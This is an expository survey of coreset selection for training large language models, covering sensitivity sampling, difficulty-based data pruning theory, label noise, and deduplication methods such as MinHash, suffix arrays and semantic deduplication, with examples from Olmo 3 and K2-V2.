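# Coreset selection for training large language models

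## What a coreset is and what it means for language models

Coreset selection means choosing a small part of a pool of training data so that a model trained on it performs at least as well as one trained on the whole pool. The word comes from computational geometry, where researchers in the early 2000s used it for a small set of points that could replace a much larger one in a calculation. Machine-learning researchers adopted it for clustering and regression, and later for neural networks. For large language models, the main attraction of coreset selection is that it reduces the computing needed for training, which grows in direct proportion to the amount of text.

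### How a language model learns, and the cost

A language model reads text as tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. Given the beginning of a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside the network, so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. The loss measures how far the model falls short. For a text of T tokens, Tang, Li and Chen (2026), in *GRACE*, write it as

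loss = −(1/T) × the sum, over all tokens, of log p(token | the tokens before it).

A model that gives the right token a probability of one half at every step has a loss of 0.69. If the probability is 1 in 100, the loss is 4.6. Researchers often report the exponential of the loss, called perplexity, which is 2 in the first case and 100 in the second.

The training program uses the loss on an example to compute a gradient, which has one number per parameter and gives the direction in which that example would move the model's parameters. The program averages the gradients of a batch of examples, moves the parameters a small step, and repeats this with the next batch. One full pass over the training set is an epoch. Choosing a coreset means choosing which examples are used to update the parameters.

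*Controllable AI* (2026) describes the three usual stages of training. Pretraining, by far the largest, teaches the model to predict general text and gives it most of its abilities. Supervised fine-tuning continues with the same loss on a much smaller set of demonstrations. When these are pairs of requests and good responses, it is usually called instruction tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and is trained to make those with higher rewards more likely. The reward is based on human preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Real models often have further steps in between. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models with a "midtraining" stage and a long-context stage after pretraining, and a round of preference tuning before reinforcement learning.

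The stages differ greatly in size. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in the next two stages, and 45 billion in the rest of training.

Training takes about 6 floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter per token, and *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a code-writing model, shows where the 6 comes from. In the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOPs. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about 4 because it needs gradients for both the weights and the inputs. This rule leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, and that part grows with the length of the text. A token seen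 in two epochs counts twice, as *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) spells out in its accounting.

For the Olmo 3 model, pretraining takes about 6 × 7 billion parameters × 5.93 trillion tokens, or 2.5 × 10²³ FLOPs. One pass over a coreset of a tenth of the tokens would take 2.5 × 10²². By the same rule, training on the 45 billion tokens of the last stages takes less than a hundredth of the pretraining compute, though reinforcement learning also uses compute to generate the model's answers. Saving compute is therefore a strong reason to select pretraining data but a weaker one to select fine-tuning data, which people usually select in the hope of a better model.

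### The definition from geometry

Researchers first used coresets to measure shapes. *Geometric Approximation via Coresets* (Agarwal, Har-Peled and Varadarajan, 2005) surveys methods for approximating quantities such as the diameter or width of a set of points. Its coreset is a plain subset whose measure is at least 1 − ε times that of the full set, where ε is a small permitted error. A random sample can badly underestimate the diameter, because the diameter depends on the two points farthest apart and the sample will probably miss them.

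The coresets that matter for machine learning have weighted points. Har-Peled and Mazumdar (2003), in *Coresets for k-Means and k-Median Clustering and their Applications*, studied clustering, where the task is to place k centres so that the points lie close to them. In k-means, this means minimising the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. They laid a grid around a rough set of centres, finer near the centres and coarser farther out, kept one point from each occupied cell, and weighted it by the number of points in the cell. For any k centres, the weighted sum over the kept points is close to the sum over the full dataset.

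In general form, let P be the full set of points and C a weighted subset. A query q is any candidate solution, such as a placement of centres. C is a coreset of P if, for every query q,

|cost(P, q) − cost(C, q)| ≤ ε × cost(P, q).

The guarantee is useful mainly because it holds for every query. An algorithm can therefore search for the best solution using C alone, without knowing in advance which queries the search will reach. Bachem, Lucic and Krause (2017), in *Practical Coreset Constructions for Machine Learning*, show that, for ε below one third, the best solution on the coreset has a loss on the full data at most 1 + 3ε times the lowest possible. They call a set a strong coreset if the guarantee holds for all queries and a weak coreset if it covers only the best solution.

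A small example shows why weights help. If seven points are at 0 and one is at 8, their mean is 1. Of the 28 possible pairs of points, 21 (75%) leave out the 8 and have a mean of 0. The other seven pairs have a mean of 4. These estimates average to the true mean of 1, but no single pair gives it.

If we keep one of the zeros with weight 7 and the 8 with weight 1, the weighted mean is (7 × 0 + 1 × 8) / 8 = 1, the same as the mean of the full set. The sum of squared distances from any query position x is also the same for both sets, 7x² + (x − 8)², so ε is zero.

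Nobody can pick such points by eye from a large data set, so sensitivity sampling draws points at random, with higher probability for points of higher sensitivity. A point's sensitivity is the largest share of the total cost that it can make up under any query. For the point at 8 it is 1, since all the cost comes from that point when the query is at 0. For each zero it is 1/7, reached when the query is at 8 and the seven zeros share the cost equally. *Introduction to Coresets* (Maalouf, Jubran and Feldman, 2021) gives a formula that produces the same values, in which a point's sensitivity grows with its squared distance from the mean.

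The sensitivities add up to 2. The method draws each point with probability equal to its sensitivity divided by that total, so the 8 comes up half the time and each zero one time in fourteen. It then corrects for the tilt by giving each drawn point the weight

total sensitivity / (number of draws × the point's own sensitivity).

With two draws, a zero gets weight 7 and the 8 gets weight 1. Half the time, the draws produce one of each and the result is exact. The chance of missing the 8 falls to 25%. Both draws can still produce the same value, so in practice people take more than two.

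The advantage of sensitivity sampling grows with the size of the data set. With a million points, all at 0 except one, the sensitivities still add up to 2 and each draw still has a one-half chance of picking the odd point. Ten draws therefore miss it about 0.1% of the time, compared with 99.999% for ten uniform draws. Bachem and colleagues use a data set of this kind to show that a uniform sample may have to be nearly as large as the data itself. By their bound for a single query, sensitivity sampling with a total sensitivity of 2 needs about 740 draws for an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of points.

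A guarantee for all queries takes more draws, and the sensitivities must first be estimated. For k-means, Bachem and colleagues use a quick, rough clustering to compute an upper bound on each point's sensitivity. Points that are far from their centre or in small clusters get high bounds. *Approximation Preserving Coresets* (2026) gives the coreset's size as roughly k/ε⁴ points, ignoring slowly growing factors, however large the original set is.

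### What is lost with neural networks

For a language model, a query would be a complete setting of its parameters, and the cost would be the loss on the pool. A network with billions of parameters is so flexible that, for almost any example, some setting does well on nearly all the others and badly on that one. Nearly every example therefore has a high sensitivity, and the total sensitivity grows with the size of the pool. Feldman (2020), in *Introduction to Core-sets*, gives high sensitivities as a usual reason that a problem has no small coreset, and notes that researchers then tend to change the definition.

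Axiotis, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2024) proved a weaker form of the guarantee in *Data-Efficient Learning via Clustering-Based Sensitivity Sampling*. They cluster the examples by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. They run the large model only on the k cluster centres, then draw examples with a probability that rises with the loss at the nearest centre and the distance to that centre. If examples with similar embeddings have similar losses, a weighted sample of around 1/ε² examples reproduces the whole pool's total loss to within a fraction ε, plus an extra error that is small when the clusters are tight.

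The assumption is necessary because if a single example, picked at random, has a loss of 1 and all the others have 0, no method can estimate the total reliably without running the model on a large part of the pool. That example is like the lone point at 8, except that its position doesn't distinguish it from the others. The assumption held fairly well on an English–German translation data set. On average, an example's loss was much closer to the loss of its cluster's centre than to that of a random example, even though the embeddings came from a small model and the losses from a much larger one.

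Even so, the theorem covers only one query, the model before it is trained on the sample. Axiotis and colleagues argue that training on a sample with typical losses should also produce a similar model, which is plausible, but the theorem does not prove it. An earlier result by Sener and Savarese (2018) does cover the model after training, but it assumes that the model reaches zero loss on the sample.

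Most work on neural networks therefore uses a looser definition, in which a coreset is a subset that trains a model about as good as one trained on the full data. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as finding the subset within a size limit whose model has the lowest expected loss on new data. Tang and colleagues define it as finding the weighted subset whose model comes closest to the test score of a model trained on all the data. Solving either problem exactly is impractical because it would mean training on every possible subset, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten examples from a hundred. Practical methods optimise a substitute objective and then test how well the trained model performs.

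### Three aims under one name

A subset that trains a better model than the full data does is excellent by Moser and colleagues' definition, but by Tang and colleagues' formula it is worse than a subset that trains an equally good model. Researchers use the term "coreset" for three separate aims.

Coreset selection for language models can have one of three goals. The first is to match the model trained on the full data while using less data, which is the geometric idea of a coreset. The second is to train a better model than the full data would produce, by removing examples that are harmful or add nothing. The third is to fit the model to a chosen task, usually with the help of a target set, which is a few examples of what the model should do well.

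The word "coreset" is used for subsets of training data chosen with different aims. Suppose one fifth of a pool of web pages is spam. A subset meant to reproduce the result of training on the whole pool keeps the spam at one fifth. A subset meant to train a better model than the whole pool would leaves the spam out. A subset meant for a model that answers medical questions leaves out the spam and most of the good pages about football. A method that does well at one of these aims may do badly at another. Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*, conclude from their survey of the field that the best subset depends on the task and the budget, so a claim that a method "selects the best data" means little without a stated purpose.

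### Proxy models, criteria and the random baseline

Selecting a coreset also takes compute. Scoring each example in the pool with a model requires only a forward pass, which takes 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, a third of the compute needed to train that model on the example for one epoch. If a developer scores the whole pool with the model to be trained, then trains on half of it once, this saves only a sixth of the compute needed to train on the whole pool once. Keeping two thirds or more of the pool would save nothing.

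The usual remedy is a proxy model, a small model that scores the examples in place of the large one. If the proxy has a hundredth of the parameters, scoring takes very little compute and the saving returns to almost a half. This assumes that the small model ranks the examples much as the large one would.

The criteria fall into a few families. Deduplication removes repeated text before any scoring. Quality and similarity methods rank documents by how closely they resemble preferred text or a target set, often using a quality classifier, a small model trained to distinguish preferred text from other text. Difficulty methods measure the model's loss or uncertainty on each example and prefer examples where it is high, or sometimes moderate. Coverage methods use embeddings to spread the selection across all the kinds of examples in the pool. Gradient methods choose examples that would change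 the model's parameters in the same way as the full data or a target set. They reflect the training process most closely, but computing a gradient for every example with the full model takes as much compute as an epoch of training.

Any of these has to beat the random baseline, a uniformly random subset of the same size. A fair comparison may need a larger random subset, since the computing used to score the pool in the example above could have trained the model on another third of it. The baseline is also stronger than the example of the lone 8 suggests. Moser and colleagues, whose survey deals mostly with image classification, report that random subsets can be competitive when the data set is large and varied, because so many examples are redundant that a random choice still covers most of what the data set contains. Random selection tends to fall behind when more than about 90% of the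 data is removed.

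## When a subset can beat the full data

A subset can only beat the whole pool by leaving out something that holds the model back. It might match or beat the full data because the pool is redundant, some of its examples are wrong, the training budget is too small to use everything, or the pool differs from the task. Not all of these reasons apply when computing is unlimited.

### Four reasons a subset can win

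After a model has trained on a thousand clear explanations of photosynthesis, one more changes little. Leaving out such redundant text saves training compute and loses almost nothing, but it usually only lets a subset match the full data, not beat it.

Wrong examples do harm as well as using up computing. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, express the harm as lost data. If every example has one of two labels and a random share η of the labels is wrong, D examples are worth about D × (1 − 2η)² correct ones. With 10% of the labels wrong, 1,000 examples are worth 640 correct ones. Removing exactly the wrong ones would leave 900, and even a filter that also removed a quarter of the correct ones would leave 675. The penalty was milder when Subramanyam and colleagues added noise to the training text of translation and language models, where the effective amount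 of data fell by a smaller proportion than its quality did.

A developer who has only enough compute to train on a fraction of the available data must use either a random subset or a better-chosen one. *TBDFiltering* (2026) compares these options for models each trained on 172 billion tokens from three web data sets. Models trained on filtered tokens did significantly better on eight tasks than models trained on a uniform random sample.

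Finally, a subset can beat the full data when some of the pool is irrelevant to the task, as football pages are to a medical model. Leaving those pages out frees training time and model capacity for more relevant text.

### What unlimited computing changes

If a developer can train a model of any size on a fixed pool of data for as long as it keeps improving, the compute budget is no longer a reason to select a subset. The budget's influence seems to fade gradually as compute grows. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), the best share of one web pool to keep rose from about the top 3% towards the top 10% as the training budget increased.

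If computing is not a constraint, removing redundant examples can at best match the results of training on the full data. But weighting every example equally isn't always the best way to use the data. Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023), in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, trained a simple classifier on 34,345 images and chose subsets without looking at the labels. They could discard up to 60% of the images with little change in test error, and some subsets gave a lower error than the full set. Their theory offers an explanation for models with few parameters. Dropping examples without reweighting the rest can make the average loss rise more steeply around its minimum, so chance variation in the data moves the solution less. More computing would not remove this advantage, though nobody has shown that it carries over to large language models.

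A mismatch between the training data and the task matters much less once the model is large enough. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, prove this for a simple linear model that learns several tasks at once and can tell their inputs apart. The tasks interfere with one another when the model has too little capacity, but with enough it fits each task as well as if it had learned that task alone. Developers who need a small model, perhaps to reduce running costs, therefore still have a reason to select data.

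The model must also be able to tell which kind of text it is reading. Mohri and colleagues added web documents with shuffled words to a training set. This improved the average loss of a large enough model on ordinary text, but the advantage disappeared on the first token of each document, where the model cannot yet tell whether the words are shuffled.

Wrong examples remain harmful if they look just like correct ones. A model that reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it, however large the model is. Mohri and colleagues assume that a well-trained large model predicts by a vote of its training examples, in which those similar to the current input count more. Under this assumption, a filter helps only if it keeps a larger share of the correct examples than of the wrong ones. If 80% of the relevant text is correct, and a filter keeps 90% of the correct text but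 45% of the wrong text, the correct share rises to 89%. A filter that removes nearly all the relevant text, both correct and wrong, can make the answer worse.

How much a subset can gain depends on how common such errors are. Mohri and colleagues had a language model check web documents against exam questions in four subjects. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents per question supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it, so about 94% of the documents that did either were correct. The check was small, but it fits their main finding that unfiltered web text beat the filtered versions once they trained with enough compute.

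### Pruning by difficulty

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) began the modern theory of the subject with *Beyond neural scaling laws*. Test error usually falls as a power of the number of training examples, and the exponent is often small. Going from 3% error to 2% might take ten times as much data. For one large language model they cite an exponent of 0.095, so ten times the data multiplies the loss by only about 0.8. They argued that this slow progress is a sign of redundancy, because each new random example adds less information than the one before.

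They tested this idea on a perceptron, a classifier that gives each input one of two labels according to which side of a flat boundary it lies on. A "teacher" perceptron labels random inputs, and a "student" tries to recover the teacher's boundary from the labels. To prune the data, they first briefly train a rough probe student and use it to compute each example's margin, which is its distance from the probe's boundary, counted as negative if the probe gets the label wrong. The smaller the margin, the harder the example. A fresh student then learns from the examples they keep.

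The best choice depends on the number of examples per parameter of the student. Hard examples work best when data is plentiful because they show exactly where the boundary runs. When data is scarce, keeping the hardest examples is worse than choosing at random, and easy examples work better because they at least show roughly which way the boundary faces. Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch in a neural network trained on small photographs.

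Pruning also changes how quickly the error falls. With random examples, it falls in inverse proportion to their number. If the developer always keeps the same fraction of the pool, choosing hard examples, the error falls faster at first but then returns to the same power law. To preserve the advantage, the developer must keep a smaller fraction as the pool grows. In theory, the error then falls at least exponentially with the number of examples kept.

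That result requires a perfect ranking of difficulty. If the probe's boundary is 10° from the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of a very large pool brings no further gain. At 20° the limit is 46%. A probe that is 10° off mislabels only 10/180, or 5.6%, of the inputs, so very heavy pruning brings no further gain even with a fairly accurate probe.

Results on real images were more modest. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs, the best methods could discard around 20% of the training images without losing accuracy. Most methods that had worked on smaller collections did poorly on ImageNet. Every method made the imbalance between classes worse, and Sorscher and colleagues had to correct for this. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues more broadly that methods which score each example separately are unsuitable for keeping 30% of the data or less, because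 most of them then do worse than random selection.

### Adding wrong labels and an imperfect pruner

Sorscher and colleagues' theory assumes that the teacher labels every example correctly. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2026) also allows for wrong training labels.

Each example is a list x of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Its true label is the sign of x·w\* (+1 or −1), where w\* is a fixed list of weights. The training labels come from a "generator", a second classifier with weights w_g. A third classifier, the "pruner", with weights w_o, selects which examples to keep.

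Two cosines measure the quality of the generator and the pruner. ρ is the cosine of the angle between w_g and w\*, and ρ\* is the cosine of the angle between w_o and w\*. Two flat boundaries that differ by an angle θ disagree on a share θ/π of the inputs, so

generator's error = (1/π) arccos ρ, and pruner's error = (1/π) arccos ρ\*.

If ρ is 0.9, the angle is 25.8° and the generator mislabels 14.4% of the examples. It still mislabels 4.5% when ρ is 0.99, and when ρ is 0 its labels are no better than guesses.

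The pruner calls an example hard if it lies close to the pruner's own boundary and easy if it lies far away. One version of the rule looks only at this distance. Another also drops examples whose label differs from the pruner's. The student is a linear classifier that minimises

(1/n) × the sum of pᵢ (xᵢ·w − yᵢ)² / 2 + (λ/2) ‖w‖²,

where n is the number of examples, pᵢ is 1 for a kept example and 0 for a dropped one, and λ sets a penalty on large weights. This problem has an exact solution. Dohmatob and colleagues derive the student's test error for large n and d, and in their simulations the formula was off by 1.8% on average.

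They then ask which examples to keep if the share kept is fixed and data is very plentiful. With an excellent pruner, the answer depends on the generator:

- If the generator is also excellent, keeping the hardest examples gives the lowest error.
- If the generator is poor, keeping the easiest examples gives the lowest error.

This happens because a generator with a tilted boundary makes most of its mistakes close to the true boundary. With ρ at 0.9, it mislabels about 42% of examples at a distance of 0.1 from the true boundary, but only 2% of those at a distance of 1. A poor generator is therefore most likely to mislabel the hard examples, which are the most informative when their labels are right.

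The gain can be large. With unlimited data from that generator, a student trained on everything copies the generator and reaches the same 14.4% error. More data or compute would not help, because the labels are wrong in a consistent direction. If a perfect pruner keeps only the easiest 32% of the examples, the student's error is about 1.3% by Dohmatob and colleagues' formula. Keeping the hardest 32% leaves the error near 14%. But the perfect pruner in this example is also a perfect classifier, so its choices give the student some information about the correct labels.

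The theorem compares subsets of equal size and does not cover training on the full set. If all the labels are right and data is unlimited, a student trained on the full set also finds the true boundary. So when the labels are right, a subset of hard examples can beat the full set only if the data is plentiful for the size of the model but still finite.

### When keeping everything wins

Dohmatob and colleagues used simulations to compare subsets with the full data in four cases, combining either 100 or 5,000 examples with either a perfect generator or a poor one. In each case, they kept varying shares of the hard examples. Keeping all the examples gave the lowest error in three of the four cases. A small set of hard examples gave the lowest error only with 5,000 examples and a perfect generator.

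This shows that "less is more" is the exception for hard examples, but it does not show that selection is useless when labels are poor. The grid did not include keeping easy examples, which the theorem recommends for a poor generator, and the pruner used with the poor generator was no better than the generator itself. For the perfect generator, a footnote gives the pruner a cosine of 0.5 with the generator and 1 with the truth. This is impossible because a perfect generator points in the same direction as the truth, so it is unclear which pruner produced the one win for a subset.

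In their ImageNet experiment, Dohmatob and colleagues compared training on easy and hard examples, using one trained image model both to label the images and to judge their difficulty. With 160,000 images, a new model learned better from the easy examples. With 1.2 million, it learned better from the hard ones and came close to the accuracy of a model trained on the true labels. In a separate test, selecting hard, valid examples prevented a decline over repeated rounds of self-training.

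The larger image set provided more examples and also improved the labelling model, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Sorscher and colleagues had seen a similar switch when only the amount of data changed. Together, the two experiments are fairly convincing evidence that the switch happens in image classifiers, but a developer can't use them to predict where it will happen on a new data set.

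### Finding the better subset

A good subset may exist without any practical way to find it. In *Towards Faithful Data Selection*, Inane, Haghifam and colleagues (2026) prove that for some problems no method can reliably find one, even with unlimited computing, unless it can also check its choice against extra examples (a validation set) that far outnumber the training examples.

The proof uses data with about as many rare kinds of example as there are training examples. The labels of different kinds are related, so a few examples can reveal the label of a kind that never appears in the training set. The test covers only some of the kinds. Someone who knew which kinds were tested could keep only the examples needed to work out their labels. Without that knowledge, a selection method has to preserve information about every kind. The full training set contains that information, but a subset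 of less than a third of it cannot.

The proof concerns specially built worst cases, and the error it guarantees is tiny, at most about 0.002%, so it doesn't mean that selection usually fails. But it is a reason to be careful with rare examples, which can look useless until a test depends on them. It also shows that the other theories make a strong assumption by relying on a perfect pruner.

### How far this applies to language models

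Dohmatob and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only two labels and linear classifiers, and leaves out the effects of training for several epochs. The theory can offer some guidance on the effects of wrong labels and example difficulty, but it does not model a computing budget, so it can't be used to work out how many tokens to keep for a given budget.

A linear classifier has a single boundary, so wrong labels in one region can tilt it everywhere. But a large language model can learn that the same sentence continues differently in a joke forum than in a chemistry textbook. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) describes a similar pattern in human labelling, where using all the raw labels tends to be more efficient if the model can represent all the uncertainty in them, and cleaning them tends to be safer if it cannot. The theory therefore probably overstates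 the harm to a large language model from bad text that the model can recognise by its context.

Difficulty is also harder to define for text. Kolossov and colleagues point out that measuring uncertainty by distance from a boundary is fairly specific to two-label problems. In the linear model with correct labels, an example near the boundary always helps to locate it. The nearest equivalent for text is a high loss. But a random password also has a high loss, and the model learns nothing useful from it, so keeping the documents with the highest loss could fill the training set with noise.

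The theory fits best where a single source, the generator, supplies all the answers, as when one model writes solutions to train another. Dohmatob and colleagues use it to explain the success of two small sets of reasoning problems, s1 and LIMO. In one place they identify the generator as the model being trained, but in another they note that a stronger model wrote the solutions. Under the theory, whether easy or hard problems are better depends on the quality of the generator, so the two readings could lead to opposite choices. A developer would need to measure how often the solutions are correct before using the theory to choose between easy and hard problems.

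## Removing duplicates before anything is scored

A large share of any web collection consists of copies. Common Crawl, the public archive that supplies most pretraining pools, visits the same sites repeatedly. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an open language model, lists other causes, such as templates that appear millions of times and well-regarded articles that other sites repost. Training on copies wastes computing and can also make the model worse.

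### What duplicates do to a model

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, measured the harm from repeated documents on small models of 34 million to 344 million parameters. In each run with repetition, 90% of the tokens came from documents the model saw once, and the other 10% came from a smaller set of documents it saw R times each. As R rose, the set shrank, which kept the total amount of repeated text the same.

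The models did worst at intermediate values of R. The largest model did worst when a set of about 5 million tokens was repeated roughly 100 to 150 times. Its loss then matched that of a model trained without repetition on 67% of the compute. If the repeated tokens had simply had no effect, the equivalent figure would have been closer to 90%.

A likely reason is that memorising a set of that size takes up capacity the model needs for everything else. A tiny set takes up little capacity, and a model can't memorise a large set after only a few repetitions. Chudnovsky and colleagues found a similar peak in a linear regression with duplicated examples, so the effect is probably not specific to language models. The 67% comes from a curve fitted to only six training runs, on models far smaller than commercial ones. It shows that the harm can be serious, but it doesn't predict how large the harm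 will be elsewhere.

Duplicates also lead models to reproduce their training text. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a cleaned web data set. Models trained on deduplicated text produced memorised passages about a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy or better. They also found that more than 4% of the validation text in standard data sets overlapped with the training text, which makes a model look better than it is.

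Removing duplicates first prevents them from distorting the later steps. A quality classifier gives every copy of a page the same score, so a rule that keeps the top tenth of documents may keep thousands of copies of one page. A proxy model trained on many copies of a page predicts it easily, whatever its content. Scoring the copies also takes extra computing. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual web data set, reports that developers often leave deduplication until last because it takes a lot of computing. The data set's developers moved the step ahead of filtering so that each filtering experiment would show how good the final data set was.

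### Exact and near-identical documents

Exact deduplication uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short number. Identical texts always get the same number, while changing a single letter gives an unrelated one. A program computes the number for every document and keeps one document from each group with matching numbers. This is fast and very rarely removes a unique document, but it misses copies that differ even slightly, such as by a date in the footer.

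MinHash, which Andrei Broder introduced in 1997, catches such near copies. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words. The similarity s of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in either. Changing one word in the middle of a 100-word page alters 5 of its 96 runs. The two versions then share 91 of 101 runs, so s is 0.90. With runs of 13 words, the length used in *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open 70-billion-parameter model, the same edit lowers s to 0.74.

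A pool of 10 billion documents contains about 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs, far too many to compare one by one. MinHash gives every run of words a random-looking number and keeps only the smallest number in each document. Each distinct run in a pair of documents is equally likely to have the pair's smallest number, and the two documents' minimums match when both contain that run. The chance of a match is therefore s, the fraction of the pair's distinct runs that appear in both documents.

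Repeating this with 100 hash functions gives each document a signature of 100 numbers. The program cuts the signature into 20 bands of 5 and flags two documents if all five numbers agree in at least one band. A given band agrees with probability s⁵, so

probability of flagging a pair = 1 − (1 − s⁵)²⁰.

To find the matches, the program only has to group documents by the contents of each band. The number and size of the bands set the threshold. The second column below uses the *FineWeb2* setting of 14 bands of 8.

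| Similarity s | 20 bands of 5 | 14 bands of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 97% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 92% |

Switching from 20 bands of 5 to 14 bands of 8 raises the similarity at which a pair has an even chance of being flagged from 0.51 to 0.68, though the signatures are almost the same length. With 20 bands of 5, the program flags nearly half of the pairs that share half their text, such as two product pages built on one template, and one page of each flagged pair may be removed. With 14 bands of 8, it keeps nearly all of those pages but misses 8% of the pairs with a similarity of 0.8, compared with 0.04% for 20 bands of 5. A developer can avoid much of this trade-off by using loose bands to find candidate pairs and then computing their true similarity.

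### Repeated passages

MinHash can miss a paragraph shared by two otherwise different pages. If each page has 1,000 words and the shared paragraph has 100, s is about 0.05, and 20 bands of 5 would flag the pair less than once in 100,000 times. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split a web data set into lines after MinHash had removed the near-identical documents, and found that about 11% of the remaining text was in lines that occurred more than 20 times (*Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*).

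A suffix array finds repeated passages of any length, in any position. It lists every position in the collection, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Copies of a passage end up side by side in the list, so the program only has to compare neighbours and count how many characters they share. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of search to prepare data for a small model at the video company Bilibili. *Index SLM Technical Report* says the search found a drop-down menu of month names that occurred 156,000 times in Common Crawl and that none of their other methods could identify.

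Building a suffix array for trillions of tokens takes a lot of computing resources, so developers usually divide the collection into shards and search each one separately, which misses duplicates in different shards. Wang and colleagues calculate the effect when a pipeline deletes every copy of a passage that appears two or more times in the same shard. If a passage has C copies spread at random over N shards, each copy survives with probability (1 − 1/N)^(C−1). With 100 shards, 99% of the copies survive when a passage occurs twice, but a passage that occurs 1,000 times will usually be removed completely. Developers choose the number of shards to suit their computers, but it also affects how much text they keep.

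### Repeated meanings

Two articles can tell the same story in different words and share almost no runs of text, so semantic deduplication compares their embeddings. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known method, SemDeDup. It groups the embeddings into clusters, compares the items within each cluster, and keeps only one from each set whose embeddings are very close together. On a large set of captioned images, they removed half of the data with little loss in model performance. On C4, which is already partly cleaned, they reported smaller gains in efficiency.

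Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) at Meta used the idea for a small model in *MobileLLM-R2*. They first removed exact copies, then documents whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.92. The two steps removed 11.6% of the tokens in their pool. Most of the overlap was between data sets that different teams had built from Common Crawl, which shows why developers need to deduplicate across sources as well as within them.

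Removing semantic duplicates may matter more as models improve. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that, as models become more capable, texts with the same meaning produce increasingly similar gradients and so begin to act like exact copies. Larger pools also contain more of these texts. But two texts with similar embeddings don't always contain the same facts. Two drug leaflets that differ only in the dose would have very similar embeddings, so a loose similarity threshold could remove information that appears nowhere else.

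### Olmo 3's three stages

*Olmo 3* reports how many web pages each stage removed. Simple rules, such as limits on length and on the share of symbols, cut 252.6 billion documents to about 38.7 billion. Exact hashing then removed 67% of those, leaving 12.8 billion.

To remove the near copies, the developers ran MinHash in 32 shards, computed the true similarity of every pair within each group it found, and kept the most recently crawled page. This removed another 23% and left 9.8 billion documents.

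In the last stage, they used suffix arrays to search 57 shards for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, roughly 80 English words. They kept at least one copy of each passage and also removed short scraps of text between two repeated passages. This removed 14% of the text but barely changed the number of documents, which fell to 9.7 billion. Altogether, the three stages removed 75% of the documents. Ai2's page for the data set, *Dolma 3 Pool*, lists 9.67 billion remaining web documents with 8.14 trillion tokens.

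After removing duplicates, the developers sorted the pages by topic and scored them with a quality classifier. Another reason they removed so much was to have a clean dataset in which they could later repeat the best documents on purpose.

### Copying as a sign of quality

People tend to repost what they value, and a page that stays online for years turns up in many crawls. Removing all the copies throws this evidence away. *Olmo 3* calls the number of copies a weak signal of quality and accepts the loss. *K2-V2* uses it. Its developers also deduplicated the whole pool first, but they recorded how many copies each document had and gave the survivor a sampling weight:

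- 3 for a web page with 2 to 5 copies
- 5 for up to 100 copies
- 8 for up to 1,000 copies
- 10 for more than 1,000 copies.

The developers chose these weights by judgement, guided by some small experiments, and published no test that isolates their effect. The top weight is hard to defend, because *K2-V2* notes that groups of 1,000 or more copies usually contain disclaimers, terms and conditions, and other templates. The weight probably did little harm, since such pages made up only about 0.01% of the training mix.

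*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) provides better evidence that the copy count is useful. A uniform random sample of a web data set that had already passed a quality filter trained a significantly better model than a sample taken after removing all duplicates. When the training budget is much smaller than the pool, a random sample contains few repeats anyway, but it is more likely to include a page with many copies.

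The same effect may explain a surprising result from Wang and colleagues. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 295 billion tokens from each of several versions of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and averaged its scores on eight tests.

| Version of the data | Tokens available | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No further deduplication | 6.28 trillion | 51.89 |
| MinHash only | 1.01 trillion | 51.51 |
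| MinHash, then one copy of each passage | 0.80 trillion | 52.14 |
| MinHash, then suffix arrays in shards | 0.94 trillion | 52.79 |
| MinHash, then a graded number of copies | 0.91 trillion | 52.90 |

MinHash removed five sixths of the data, and the score fell slightly. But each model was trained on less than 5% of the full collection, so a page with 20 copies would have appeared about once on average. Training on most of the 6.28 trillion tokens would have included most of the copies, and the comparison might have come out differently.

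The graded version keeps more copies of passages that are short or fairly rare. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, a 200-character passage keeps 4 copies if it occurs 5 times, 8 if it occurs 33 times, and only 1 if it occurs 1,000 times. Passages of 512 characters or more keep one copy however often they occur. The graded version did better than keeping one copy of every passage, though its lead of 0.11 points over suffix arrays is too small to mean much.

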